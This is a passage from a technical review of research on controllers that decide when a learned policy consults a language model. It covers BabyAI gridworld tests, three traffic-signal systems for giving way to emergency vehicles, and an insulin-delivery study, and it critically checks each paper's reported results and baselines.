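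This is a problem for the argument against uncertainty triggers, which held that advice helps most in a familiar state with a near tie. In the opening example, advice helped because the answer was evidence about which move was better. Shihab and colleagues describe a version of the controller that uses answers as evidence to update its estimates, and they tested it on an artificial problem where the adviser's reliability was known. They had no reliability figures for Qwen in BabyAI, so there Qwen's answer is used only to suggest an action that the base policy has already rated.

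### What the two theorems guarantee

The theorem about execution assumes that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true value of every action in every state the controller visits lies between its low estimate *L* and its high estimate *U*. An action's true value is its return if all later play is optimal. When this assumption holds, the best action's true value is at most the largest *U*, and the advised action's true value is at least its own *L*. The test requires the largest *U* to be at most *ε* above that *L*, so executed advice is at most *ε* worse than the best action.

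To cover a whole run, the theorem also assumes a limit *R* on the base policy's own accumulated shortfall. The limit must hold on the states that the policy visits with advice mixed in, because advice changes what it learns from. The expected total shortfall is then at most

$$R + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{advised steps}} \varepsilon\Big] + \delta T H,$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *H* is the length of an episode. This limits the damage from advice but does not show that asking is worthwhile, since a controller that never asks has no advised steps to add to the bound. The BabyAI runs used a tolerance of 0.25, on tasks where the most an episode can earn is 1. A single advised move could cost a quarter of that and still satisfy the theorem.

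The other theorem, on consultation, assumes that the estimated gain *Δ̂* is within *β* of the true gain at every opportunity. If the gate asks, the true gain is at least *Δ̂* − *β*, which is at least the call's price *c*, so the call is worth making. If the gate does not ask, the true gain is below *c* + 2*β*, so the missed call loses less than 2*β* after subtracting its price. The total loss is therefore at most 2∑*β* compared with a gate that uses each call's true gain. Because both gates evaluate each call separately, the theorem does not account for a call's effect on later learning or the loss from running out of budget before a more valuable moment.

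### What happened in BabyAI

Shihab and colleagues used two single-room tasks. In GoToObj the agent must reach the only object in the room, and in GoToLocal it must reach the object named in the instruction. Episodes lasted up to 64 steps. Each method ran for 60 episodes from 20 random seeds, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters as advisers. The table gives the average return and total calls over the 60 episodes, with the 1.5B result before the slash and the 7B after it.

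| Gate | GoToObj return | Calls | GoToLocal return | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 / 0.057 | 3,408 / 3,403 | 0.054 / 0.061 | 3,413 / 3,391 |
| Uncertainty | 0.087 / 0.086 | 557 / 557 | 0.111 / 0.111 | 585 / 585 |
| Estimated gain, no margin | 0.117 / 0.119 | 139 / 144 | 0.107 / 0.110 | 156 / 163 |
| Estimated gain, calibrated margin | 0.122 / 0.123 | 75 / 82 | 0.116 / 0.117 | 59 / 65 |
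| Estimated gain, formal margin | 0.093 / 0.093 | 0 / 0 | 0.124 / 0.124 | 0 / 0 |

On GoToObj, the calibrated gate improved on never asking for advice by 0.029 with the smaller adviser and 0.030 with the larger. Both gains (95% intervals of about ±0.016) remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gate consulted the language model on about 2% of steps. On GoToLocal, the gate made no detectable difference.

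Always asking was clearly worse than never asking on both tasks, because the advisers' poor moves replaced those of an improving policy. The uncertainty gate, modelled on the one in ASK by Monteiro and colleagues, also scored below never asking, but the gap was within the noise on each task and barely exceeded it when the two were combined. This result may understate the harm ASK would do. The reported acceptance rate for the gate's advice was 8 to 13%, which suggests that the gate tested advice before executing it, a step ASK lacks. In an earlier GoToObj run with the 1.5B model, the gate consulted the model at nearly every step and executed its answers. It scored 0.071, against 0.188 for never asking, and each call took about 0.6 seconds.

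The returns are low because the base policy was still learning and many of its moves were deliberately random. The share of random moves fell steadily from 100% to 5% over the first 42 episodes and averaged about 38% over the whole run, and the reported return includes every episode. Under the published rule, the gate calculates a gain mainly when the base policy proposes something other than its top-rated action, so some of the improvement probably came from replacing exploratory moves. A finished policy for traffic lights or insulin would not explore, so it would not get that benefit.

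A longer GoToObj run of 500 episodes supports the same conclusion. The gate performed better early on, but by the end its advantage was 0.016 ± 0.022, too small to distinguish from zero. The exploration schedule was also longer, so this run doesn't cleanly test whether the original gain would have lasted.

Return on these tasks also does not measure safety, because nothing in the room can harm the agent or be harmed by it, and a wrong turn only wastes time. The result shows that occasional advice can help an inexperienced agent score better, but not that it prevents accidents.

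### Whether the timing of the calls mattered

The gate could have improved results by choosing good moments to ask or just by asking a sensible number of times. To separate these effects, Shihab and colleagues compared the calibrated gate with two matched-call baselines, which made the same number of calls but at random steps or as early as possible. A positive number means the gate did better.

| Task and adviser | Calls by the gate | Gain over random steps | Gain over earliest steps |
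|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj, 1.5B | 87.2 | +0.019 ± 0.018 | +0.010 ± 0.018 |
| GoToObj, 7B | 100.5 | +0.003 ± 0.017 | +0.009 ± 0.017 |
| GoToLocal, 1.5B | 59.9 | −0.014 ± 0.023 | +0.001 ± 0.022 |
| GoToLocal, 7B | 55.4 | −0.012 ± 0.024 | −0.003 ± 0.018 |

Only the first comparison with asking at random steps remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the gate never clearly beat early asking. In the main runs on GoToObj, early asking improved on never asking by 0.024 and 0.027, nearly as much as the gate did. Replacing the answer predictor with a uniform guess made no measurable difference. Most of the mechanism for choosing when to ask therefore had no visible effect on return.

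Asking for advice early is a strong baseline when a policy is still learning. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that early samples have far more influence on a deep network's learning, and that following a teacher consistently takes the student to states it would otherwise rarely reach. Neither reason applies to a policy that has finished training.

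Torrey and Taylor did find that timing mattered, but their teacher had already mastered the game and could tell which states were important, whereas the BabyAI gate relied on the estimates of a half-trained policy. On a small artificial problem where Shihab and colleagues could calibrate against exact values, the gate captured 47% of the available benefit with about one call every eight episodes. The method may work when the value estimates are good, though a policy with good estimates needs less advice.

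The gate was useful for choosing how many calls to make. Across five BabyAI tasks, the best fixed number of early calls with the 1.5B adviser ranged from 50 to 150. The gate's return was within the noise of the best fixed number's on every task, without any tuning for that task. Raising the penalty per call reduced calls as intended. On GoToObj, they fell from 4.2 per episode at a penalty of zero to 0.6 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. But the gate also made calls when advice didn't help. It made about 60 calls on GoToLocal for no benefit, and 90 on a larger grid where the base policy did just as well alone.

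### The margin for error

To calibrate the margin, Shihab and colleagues sampled 48 moments per seed and simulated what followed with and without a call. They treated the difference in return as the correct answer and measured the error in the gate's estimate against it. They set the margin from the 45th smallest of the 48 errors, after scaling. If later moments resemble the sampled ones, a margin chosen this way covers the error at least 90% of the time.

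That figure is an average over all moments, most of which were easy. In more than half, the adviser named the action that the base policy already preferred, so the error was zero, which lowered the margin. In a later run with 200 sampled moments, the margin covered the error 81% of the time overall but only 47% of the time when the estimated gain was positive, which is the only time the gate might consult the adviser. A separate margin for these moments raised coverage to 85%, short of the 90% target, and coverage in the worst subgroups was only 30 to 43%.

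The calibration also reveals little about the language models, because the researchers collected the data with the base policy frozen after a short warm-up, when advice almost never changed the action. The 1.5B and 7B advisers produced identical margins.

The theorem requires a wider margin that also allows for chance in the simulations. With returns between 0 and 1, *n* sampled moments, *J* independent simulations at each and a failure probability *δ*, the extra allowance is

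$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{J}}.$$

For 48 moments, 3 simulations and a failure probability of 0.1, this gives 2.14, which matches the reported formal margin. The true gain lies between −1 and 1, so an estimate in the same range is off by at most 2. The formal margin therefore always covers the error, but it is also larger than any possible estimated gain, so the gate with the guarantee never called the language model. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 5,500 simulations at each moment. The theorem does not cover the version of the gate that improved return.

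### Corrupted advice

In a separate test of the execution rule, Shihab and colleagues replaced half of the adviser's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. The rule accepted 65% of the untouched answers and 48% of the corrupted ones. Without it, the controller executed every corrupted answer. But return was 0.022 higher without the rule on GoToObj and 0.026 higher on GoToLocal, because the rule also rejected about a third of the good advice.

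The value of that trade depends on the stakes. Suppose each good answer brings a benefit *B*, each corrupted one causes a loss *L*, and the two are equally common. The rule gives up 35% of the benefit and prevents 52% of the loss, so it helps only if *L* is more than about two-thirds of *B*. The loss from a wrong turn in a BabyAI room is evidently smaller than that. A wrong insulin dose could do far more harm than a right one does good, so a rule with the same acceptance rates would be worth using there.

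The rule would still be a weak filter. It accepts 65% of good advice and 48% of bad, so it improves the ratio of good to bad overrides by a factor of only 1.35. In the earlier example, where a bad override does ten times as much harm as a good one prevents, the rule would lower the accuracy the language model needs only from about 91% to about 88%.

Stricter tolerances generally blocked more bad advice, but no setting produced a statistically supported increase in return. At a tolerance of 0.1, the controller accepted none of the corrupted answers when half of all answers were corrupted, but 50% of them when a quarter were. Those figures must rest on very few answers. At 0.05, no advised action could pass, so the gate stopped querying the language model.

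A more basic problem is that the rule evaluates advice using the base policy's own estimates, which can be wrong when the policy lacks relevant information. A traffic-signal policy that does not receive vehicle types will assign a low value to a green light for a nearly empty lane, even when an ambulance is approaching in it. If the language model recommends that green light, the controller will reject the recommendation, and because it predicts the rejection, it probably won't query the language model at all.

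GoToLocal may contain a similar gap. The published settings list the base policy's inputs as the view of the room and the agent's heading, but not the instruction. If that list is complete, the policy could not tell which object the instruction named, so its estimates would be a poor test of advice about which one to approach. However, switching off the execution rule did not raise return in GoToLocal when the advice was uncorrupted, and always asking halved return, so the advisers were probably also bad at the task.

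## Traffic signals: language models that give way to ambulances

A policy whose inputs do not distinguish ambulances from vans is poorly suited to evaluating advice about an ambulance. Three traffic-light controllers, VLMLight, iLLM-TSC and ReasonLight, therefore do not let the policy veto the language model. Pang and Wang were on all three teams, and each team tested its controller in simulation at single junctions.

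### Choosing the next green

A signal controller divides the traffic at a junction into movements, such as "from the north, turning left". It groups movements that do not cross each other into phases, then repeatedly chooses which phase gets green next, usually from three or four. In VLMLight and ReasonLight, a green lasts at least 10 seconds and a 3-second yellow follows it, so the controller needs at least 13 seconds to correct a wrong choice. Because the movements within a phase do not cross, even an absurd choice only makes people wait and cannot send two streams of cars into each other.

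The policy in VLMLight receives seven numbers for each of up to 12 movements: the vehicle flow, the highest and average lane occupancy, the type of turn, the number of lanes, whether the light is green, and whether the minimum green has passed. These inputs cover the latest five time steps, for a total of 420 numbers. The policy is rewarded for shortening the average queue. Its inputs don't include vehicle type, so it isn't trained to make ambulances wait any more or less than other traffic.

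### VLMLight: routing by camera

Wang and colleagues presented VLMLight at NeurIPS 2025. The system uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B to describe the camera views, with a prompt to report how congested the road is and whether any ambulance, police car or fire engine is clearly visible. A language model reads these descriptions and acts as a router. Its instructions are to leave normal traffic to the policy and to pass control to the slower reasoning branch if special vehicles or unusual conditions appear.

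The reasoning branch makes three calls to Qwen2.5-72B. The first call regroups the descriptions by phase, using a mapping that the designers supply. In the second, the model takes the role of a traffic police officer and picks a phase, with instructions to put emergency vehicles first and congestion second. The third checks whether the junction can show that phase now. If the check fails repeatedly, the controller executes the policy's choice.

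The test used traffic from junctions in Songdo (South Korea), Hong Kong and Massy (France). The table gives average waiting times in seconds for Songdo and Hong Kong. UniTSA is a learned policy with no camera, and the row below it shows a version of the system in which the models choose every phase without a policy.

| Controller | Songdo, all vehicles | Songdo, emergency | Hong Kong, all vehicles | Hong Kong, emergency |
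|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30-second phases | 59.68 | 49.53 | 40.00 | 53.17 |
| UniTSA | 39.53 | 22.04 | 10.29 | 5.17 |
| Vision and language models only | 48.09 | 11.05 | 17.62 | 5.86 |
| VLMLight | 39.73 | 7.48 | 11.85 | 2.17 |

In Songdo, VLMLight cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by two-thirds and added only 0.2 seconds to the average wait for all vehicles. The models on their own added more than 8 seconds to that average, and in Hong Kong even emergency vehicles waited longer under them than under UniTSA. These results support leaving routine traffic to a policy.

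Compared with the best policy, VLMLight increased average travel time by 4.5% in Hong Kong and 5.4% in Massy, and average waiting time in Hong Kong by 15%. Wang and colleagues state that travel time increased by less than 1% at every junction, but by their own figures, this is true only of Songdo. They also state that emergency travel and waiting times fell by over 60% everywhere, but emergency travel time fell by 28% in Songdo and 17% in Massy. The comparison doesn't include VLMLight's own policy running alone, so the gain from adding the language models is unknown.

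### How many ambulances

The Hong Kong recording contains 17 emergency vehicles in 30 minutes, but only the last 10 minutes were used for testing. For five of the controllers, including VLMLight, every emergency average in Hong Kong is a multiple of one-sixth of a second, as it would be if the test had six emergency vehicles, each timed to the nearest second. Even if VLMLight handled all six perfectly, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 39%.

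With only six emergency vehicles, chance has a large effect on the waiting times. UniTSA cannot recognise an ambulance, yet in Hong Kong emergency vehicles waited half as long as other vehicles with UniTSA controlling the signals. Under fixed timing, which ignores traffic, they waited 13 seconds longer than other vehicles. These differences must come mostly from when and where the six happened to arrive.

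One of the Hong Kong results is also hard to believe. Subtracting waiting time from travel time gives the time a vehicle spent moving. For emergency vehicles this was between 27 and 34 seconds under every rule-based or learned controller, and hardly depended on how good the controller was. Under VLMLight it was 11 seconds, so these vehicles would have had to drive about two and a half times as fast as under UniTSA. That seems too large a difference to come from a well-timed green, which saves only some braking and crawling. ReasonLight later tested VLMLight at the same junction and reported an emergency travel time of 32.0 seconds instead of 13.5, with almost the same waiting time. That leaves 29 seconds of movement, which is in line with the other controllers, so the later figure is probably more accurate.

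### Where the router can go wrong

Wang and colleagues do not report how often the router errs, even in the appendices. The simulator records the type of every vehicle, so they could easily tabulate missed ambulances and false alarms. The appendices do include a series of runs in which a different model took over one of the jobs.

Changing the router's language model made little difference. In Songdo, emergency travel time stayed between 49.7 and 51.3 seconds across five models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. This is unsurprising because the router only has to detect that a description mentions an ambulance. A keyword search might work as well, at least for emergency vehicles.

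Emergency travel time in Songdo depended heavily on which model described the images. It was 49.9 seconds with the 32-billion-parameter model and 48.1 with GPT-4o, but 76.1 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 80.5 with LLaVA-7B. The last two results are worse than the 69.7 seconds for UniTSA, a policy that uses no camera. Missed ambulances alone would not make VLMLight worse than its own policy, because that policy controls the signals when an ambulance is missed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker models also mistook ordinary vehicles for special ones and gave them unnecessary green lights, which would delay a real ambulance on another approach. VLMLight's own policy might also be weaker than UniTSA.

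The reasoning branch shows a similar pattern. Emergency vehicles in Songdo waited 9.03 seconds on average when the system used only the call that picks a phase. Adding the call that regroups the descriptions reduced this to 8.12 seconds, and adding the final check reduced it to 7.48. The average under UniTSA was 22.04 seconds, so the phase-picking call alone provides nearly 90% of the improvement. The regrouping call takes 3.87 seconds to apply a mapping that the designers had already written down. Ordinary code could apply it almost instantly if the image model labelled each lane in a fixed format.

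### Eleven seconds to decide

A decision that goes through the whole reasoning branch takes an average of 11.48 seconds in Songdo and about 9.4 seconds at the other two junctions, on five A100 graphics processors. Wang and colleagues argue that this fits within the 13 seconds of minimum green plus yellow. But the yellow begins only once the controller has decided to change phase, so the controller has only the 10-second minimum green to decide. In Songdo, the average decision takes about 1.5 seconds too long. The old phase would stay green a little longer, which is harmless, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take.

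Routine decisions are also slow. In Songdo, describing the images takes 5.12 seconds and the router takes another 0.75, so the fast branch can't begin for nearly 6 seconds.

This delay did not affect the waiting times in the table, because the published algorithm pauses the simulation until the controller has chosen a phase. On a real road, a vehicle travelling at the simulator's speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour would cover 160 metres in 11.48 seconds. An ambulance might already be at the stop line by the time the controller responded to its first appearance. A delay of this length could cancel much of the gain in Songdo, which was 14.6 seconds per emergency vehicle. One remedy is to keep the signals running while the model reasons in the background, as *CoLLMLight* does for networks of junctions.

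### iLLM-TSC: GPT-4 reviews every action

The older *iLLM-TSC* has no router or camera. At each 5-second step, the software indicates to GPT-4 which movements contain an emergency vehicle, so recognition is perfect by construction.

Pang and colleagues compared it with several policies over both a good radio link and the poor one, which also adds noise to the readings that get through. ADLight is an ordinary PPO policy. SARL-TSC uses recent history to cope with damaged readings. EMVLight's training takes emergency vehicles into account. The figures are average waiting times in seconds.

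| Controller | Ordinary vehicles, good link | Ordinary vehicles, poor link | Emergency, good link | Emergency, poor link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADLight | 18.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| iLLM-TSC | 16.4 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

The headline result is that iLLM-TSC cut the average wait over the poor link by 17.5%, from ADLight's 20.6 seconds to 17.0. But it was already 2.2 seconds ahead with a good link. The poor link added 2.0 seconds to ADLight's average and 0.6 to iLLM-TSC's, so GPT-4's protection against bad data accounts for perhaps 1.4 seconds of the 3.6-second lead. That is a real advantage if the numbers hold up. The poor link added 4.5 seconds to the average for SARL-TSC, which was built to handle damaged readings.

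A repair needing much less computation would be to reuse the last good reading whenever a value drops to zero while neighbouring values do not. If losses are independent and one reading in five disappears, the controller would have a reading no more than 5 seconds old 96% of the time, and queues do not change much in 5 seconds. The comparison includes neither such a controller nor iLLM-TSC's own policy without GPT-4.

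The most informative comparison for ambulances is with EMVLight. With a good link, emergency vehicles waited 10.0 seconds under EMVLight and 11.5 under iLLM-TSC, so training a policy on the missing event worked about as well as adding GPT-4. Pang and colleagues argue that EMVLight achieves this by delaying ordinary traffic, and they report a 19.4% difference between its waiting time there and iLLM-TSC's. That percentage matches the figures for a poor link. With a good link, the difference is only 1 second, or about 6%.

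The emergency columns deserve little weight. With a good link, every controller's average waiting time and travel time is a whole or half number of seconds, which suggests that each average covers just two vehicles. Under iLLM-TSC, ambulances waited 2 seconds less on average with bad data than with good. If there were two ambulances, the total difference is 4 seconds, which is probably due to chance.

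### ReasonLight: review with cameras

*ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. A vision-language model (Qwen3-VL) describes the camera views, as in VLMLight, and a language model (Qwen3) reviews every proposal from the policy, as in iLLM-TSC. The language model receives the image descriptions, a text summary of the sensor readings, the proposed phase, the phases now available and a set of traffic rules, and it can keep or replace the proposal. If its answer is unreadable or names an unavailable phase, the controller tries again up to a fixed number of times, then executes the policy's choice if none of the retries works.

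ReasonLight takes about 4 seconds on average to make a decision, so it reviews every action in less time than VLMLight takes to reach its policy, although the models and probably the hardware differ.

These are the waiting times in seconds at the two junctions in the test:

| Controller | Hong Kong, ordinary | Hong Kong, emergency | Massy, ordinary | Massy, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniTSA | 10.29 | 5.17 | 10.91 | 9.81 |
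| CCDA, another learned policy | 11.23 | 5.65 | 11.19 | 7.20 |
| ReasonLight's policy alone | 11.51 | 13.22 | 10.77 | 12.27 |
| VLMLight, run again | 16.68 | 2.57 | 13.12 | 2.04 |
| ReasonLight | 12.73 | 1.50 | 12.93 | 2.53 |

ReasonLight's advertised improvement of 88.7% is the fall in emergency vehicles' waiting time from 13.22 to 1.50 seconds in Hong Kong. This is a fair measure of what the review added to this particular policy, a comparison that VLMLight and iLLM-TSC lacked, but a poor measure of ReasonLight's advantage over policies in general. Emergency vehicles waited only 5.17 seconds under UniTSA, and ReasonLight's improvement on that is 71%, a reduction of 3.7 seconds rather than 11.7. Neither UniTSA nor ReasonLight's policy distinguishes ambulances from other vehicles, so much of the gap between 5.17 and 13.22 is presumably luck in the timing of a few arrivals, which also inflates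 the 88.7%.

ReasonLight's average of 1.50 seconds also has a spread of ±1.81, which is larger than the average. ReasonLight and the rerun of VLMLight do not differ meaningfully, as VLMLight was a little slower in Hong Kong and a little faster in Massy.

Much of the comparison is not new, since most of the Hong Kong rows for other controllers match those in the VLMLight paper to the last digit. The Hong Kong row for IntelliLight appears to be a copying error, because it contains the earlier paper's figures for a different controller at Massy. IntelliLight was joint best among the policies for emergency waiting in that paper, and the correct row would give it an emergency waiting time of 5.17 seconds instead of 8.14.

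VLMLight performed worse in the rerun than in the original. Average waiting time in Hong Kong was 16.68 seconds instead of 11.85, and emergency travel times were longer at both junctions, though only slightly in Massy. This affects the comparison between routing and reviewing, because ordinary drivers in Hong Kong wait about 4 seconds less with ReasonLight than with VLMLight by the rerun's figures, but nearly a second more by the original figures.

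Review may delay ordinary traffic less than routing does because ReasonLight's reviewer sees the policy's proposal and can keep it. When VLMLight's router raises a false alarm, the reasoning branch picks a phase from image descriptions alone, without the sensor readings or the policy's proposal, and vision-language models count vehicles badly. In a run with no emergency vehicles, ordinary vehicles waited 11.05 seconds under ReasonLight, no longer than the 11.51 seconds under the policy alone in the main test. With five emergency vehicles, the wait rose to 13.10 seconds, and the reviewer kept fewer of the policy's proposals. The added delay therefore seems to come from making way for ambulances rather than from unnecessary overrides. A count of harmful overrides would confirm or refute this, but Pang and colleagues report only how many proposals were kept.

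### What a saved second costs

In Hong Kong, ReasonLight saved each emergency vehicle 11.7 seconds and delayed each ordinary vehicle by 1.2 seconds. The recording has about 514 vehicles for every emergency vehicle, so the time saved for each emergency vehicle added roughly 630 seconds of delay across the other vehicles. This trade is worthwhile only if a second of an emergency vehicle's time is worth more than about 54 seconds of ordinary drivers' time.

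Most people would probably accept that trade-off for an ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest, but they might not for a police car on patrol. VLMLight's instructions give priority to any clearly visible police car. The ratio is rough, since the published counts imply more than 17,000 vehicles an hour through one junction, which looks too high. With fewer ordinary vehicles, the total delay to other traffic per ambulance would be lower.

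### A blocked road

Pang and colleagues also blocked one approach in Hong Kong for 50 seconds, so vehicles there could not move even on green. The policy had not been trained on closures and could respond to the growing queue by giving that approach more green time, which would make the other approaches wait without clearing the queue.

With the closure, ordinary vehicles waited 16.67 seconds on average under ReasonLight, 20.23 under VLMLight and 20.51 under the policy alone. Pang and colleagues conclude that combining images with sensor readings helps the controller to work out which phases the blockage affects. However, VLMLight was already well behind ReasonLight on the open road. Subtracting each controller's open-road figure shows how much the closure itself added, in seconds:

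| Controller | Added to ordinary waiting | Added to emergency waiting |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonLight's policy alone | 9.00 | 16.37 |
| VLMLight | 3.55 | 4.10 |
| ReasonLight | 3.94 | 4.63 |

Measured this way, VLMLight handled the closure as well as ReasonLight did, even though VLMLight didn't have the sensor readings. Both did far better than the policy. The closure results are better evidence for the language models than the ambulance results are, because a closed road changes what a green light achieves and the right response is less obvious than "let the ambulance through".

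It still does not show that the controller needed a camera. The policy's inputs include flow, occupancy and whether the light is green, over several time steps. A movement with a green light, full lanes and no flow is very probably blocked, although the paper says the structured readings cannot describe the blockage. A short rule could skip such a movement for a minute, or the designers could add random closures to the policy's training. The rule would waste one green before it reacted, which a camera could avoid. That delay matters in a closure of 50 seconds but hardly at all in roadworks that last a week.

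### How much the prompt supplies

Pang and colleagues describe ReasonLight's handling of ambulances and closures as zero-shot, meaning that neither the policy nor the language models were trained on these events. However, the designers wrote both events into the reviewer's guidelines, which include serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements.

An experiment in Hong Kong removed parts of the prompt. One version kept the camera descriptions, the sensor summary and the traffic rules but left out the guidelines and the instructions for step-by-step comparison. With this version, emergency vehicles waited 11.33 seconds, only slightly less than the 13.22 seconds under the policy alone, and ordinary vehicles waited 19.92 seconds, over 8 seconds longer than under the policy. Adding the guidelines cut the wait to 4.67 seconds for emergency vehicles and 16.12 seconds for ordinary ones.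 Adding the step-by-step instructions as well cut these waits to 1.50 and 12.73 seconds.

Qwen3 could receive notice of an approaching ambulance and still make little useful change to the signals. Its training text surely included the relevant knowledge, but the model had no instructions for weighing that knowledge against a long queue in another lane.

GPT-4 had behaved in much the same way in *iLLM-TSC*. Pang and colleagues tested it on a junction with an emergency vehicle, using three versions of the prompt. With the basic version, it identified the vehicle but mixed up the phases. With instructions for reasoning, it identified the situation correctly but still chose the phase with the most traffic. It gave way only when the prompt stated that emergency vehicles have priority. This was a single scene, but GPT-3.5 depended on the prompt in a similar way over a whole run, where the waiting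 time of emergency vehicles was about 64% lower with the full prompt than with the basic one.

These results weaken the main argument for using a language model here, that it can handle events nobody thought to list. Both events in the ReasonLight test were listed. A fairer test would use an unlisted event, such as a fallen tree, a marching band or a police officer directing traffic by hand, and leave the prompt unchanged. Newer models may well need less instruction than Qwen3 and GPT-4 did, and the same experiment would show whether they do.

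### The missing comparison with preemption

Cities have long used emergency-vehicle preemption, which needs no language model, to give ambulances green lights. A receiver at the junction picks up a radio, optical or satellite-positioning signal from the approaching vehicle. The controller ends the current phase as soon as it safely can, gives green to the ambulance's approach, holds it until the vehicle has passed and then returns to normal operation.

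Used as a gate on a learned policy, the rule shows a phase that serves the emergency vehicle's movement when the detector reports one, and otherwise executes the policy's action. It runs in a fraction of a second. In the worst case, a conflicting phase has just turned green, and the signal must complete 10 seconds of minimum green and 3 of yellow before the ambulance's light changes. A detector with a range of 180 metres gives 13 seconds of warning for an ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The ambulance would then always arrive at a green light, although a queue ahead of it might still need time to clear.

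None of the three papers compares its system with this rule. Their baselines are fixed timing, several rule-based controllers and several learned policies. Only one of these, EMVLight, treats an ambulance differently from other vehicles, and it slightly beat iLLM-TSC when the communication link was good. Any controller that knew where the ambulance was should have easily beaten the other baselines.

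The gains therefore combine the effects of extra information from the camera (or, in iLLM-TSC, from the simulator) and judgement in using it. They seem to come mostly from the information. In VLMLight, replacing the image model could eliminate the gain, while replacing the router changed almost nothing. Switching to a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the phase made little difference in Songdo or Hong Kong, although it raised emergency travel time in Massy from 45.4 to 53.7 seconds. In ReasonLight, information achieved little without written priorities, but a preemption rule contains those same priorities.

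A hybrid by Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating vision-based artificial intelligence and large language model*, makes the overlap easy to see. Its image detector, YOLO, is a conventional neural network that marks each vehicle in a view from above as a car or an emergency vehicle. The software then calculates an urgency for each phase,

$$U_p = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{d_i},$$

where the sum runs over the vehicles that phase *p* would release, *d* is a vehicle's distance from the stop line and *w* is a weight that is far larger for emergency vehicles. A learned policy proposes an initial action, and the language model makes the final decision with the urgency figures in front of it.

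If ten cars, each with a weight of 1, queue in one lane at 7-metre intervals, with the first 5 metres from the line, their urgency is 1/5 + 1/12 + … + 1/68, or about 0.50. An ambulance on an empty road outranks them if its weight is above 50 at 100 metres away, or above 12.5 at 25 metres. Choosing the phase with the highest urgency is therefore already a form of preemption. The ambulance's priority grows as it approaches, and engineers can adjust that priority by changing one number, the weight. Yao and colleagues report that their full system cut average waiting by more than 20% in scenarios with emergency vehicles, but the formula could produce much of that reduction without any language model.

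Engineers can also measure this kind of detector's error rates and tune them by moving its confidence threshold, which is harder with a free-text description. Radio transponders produce even fewer false alarms because ordinary vans don't carry them, but unlike a camera, a transponder system misses emergency vehicles that lack the equipment.

Four runs over the same traffic would separate information from judgement:

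- the policy with the true vehicle types from the simulator and the fixed rule
- the policy with the true vehicle types and the language model
- the policy with a camera detector and the fixed rule
- the full system, with camera and language model

The difference between the first two would measure the value of judgement with perfect information. The difference between the second and the fourth would measure the loss from errors in reading the images. The third is the cheap alternative that a city could buy.

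The test traffic should include scenes that the fixed rule handles badly. Two ambulances might arrive on conflicting approaches, an ambulance might be stuck behind a closure where a green light would not help, or a police car might be driving with its lights off. A language model could plausibly beat a simple rule in such cases, but a test with six ambulances and no conflicts between them would not show that advantage.

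### Waiting time and safety

All three papers call these situations safety-critical, but they measure travel time, waiting time and, in iLLM-TSC, speed. None of them counts collisions, near misses or sudden braking. In their review of earlier controllers, Pang and colleagues note that rapid signal changes encourage stop-and-go driving and can raise the risk of accidents. A gate that switches between a policy and a language model could easily cause such changes, but none of the papers reports how often the lights changed.

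Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator has no pedestrians or cyclists and does not vary the weather or lighting. Pedestrians are a serious omission, because a phase change for an ambulance can cut short the time people have to cross. Rain and darkness matter because the whole gain depends on recognising a vehicle in an image.

The simulated ambulances also wait at red lights, for nearly a minute on average under fixed timing in Hong Kong. In many countries, a real ambulance on a call is allowed to pass a red light with care, so a green light would save it less time than it does in the simulations. It would mainly spare the crew from crossing moving traffic, a danger the simulations don't measure.

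## Insulin delivery: blending a policy's dose with a language model's

Insulin studies measure the share of the day that a patient's blood glucose is too low or too high. This is a much more direct measure of harm than waiting times at a junction, which are only loosely connected to injuries.

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, because their pancreas has lost the cells that make it. An automated insulin delivery system automates much of this by linking a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. US guidelines now make these systems the preferred way to deliver insulin in type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*.

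The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High glucose does most of its damage over years, but low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. The brain becomes impaired at about 54 mg/dL, according to *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*. A controller also can't take back a dose, because insulin keeps acting for hours after the pump delivers it. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* therefore describes low glucose as the main obstacle to keeping patients in range.

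Lops and colleagues, who presented their system at the European Control Conference in July 2026, tried to build this asymmetry into the policy's reward. The main penalty at glucose *g* is

$$w\left(\frac{g-120}{60}\right)^2,$$

where *w* is 8 below 70 mg/dL, 3 above 180 and 1 in between. But the square partly cancels the weights. The penalty is 14.2 at 40 mg/dL, which is an emergency, and 14.1 at 250 mg/dL, which many patients reach after a large meal.

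### From a glucose reading to a dose

The policy is a PPO network that receives the glucose reading, its recent trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time of day. The adviser is Falcon-RW-1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model that receives the glucose reading, the time and the carbohydrates in any announced meal. Each produces a dose every 3 minutes.

Lops and colleagues fine-tuned the adviser on synthetic records. A formula generated the correct dose for each record, in units of insulin (U):

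$$\hat u = 0.05\,(g-100) + \text{random noise},$$

with negative doses set to zero. The carbohydrates and the time appear in the prompt but not in the formula. In the paper's sample record, a reading of 145 mg/dL with a 30-gram meal has a dose of 2.3 U. The formula gives 2.25 U from the glucose alone, so the meal adds nothing. A conventional dose calculator would add about 3 U for that meal, for a patient who needs 1 U per 10 grams.

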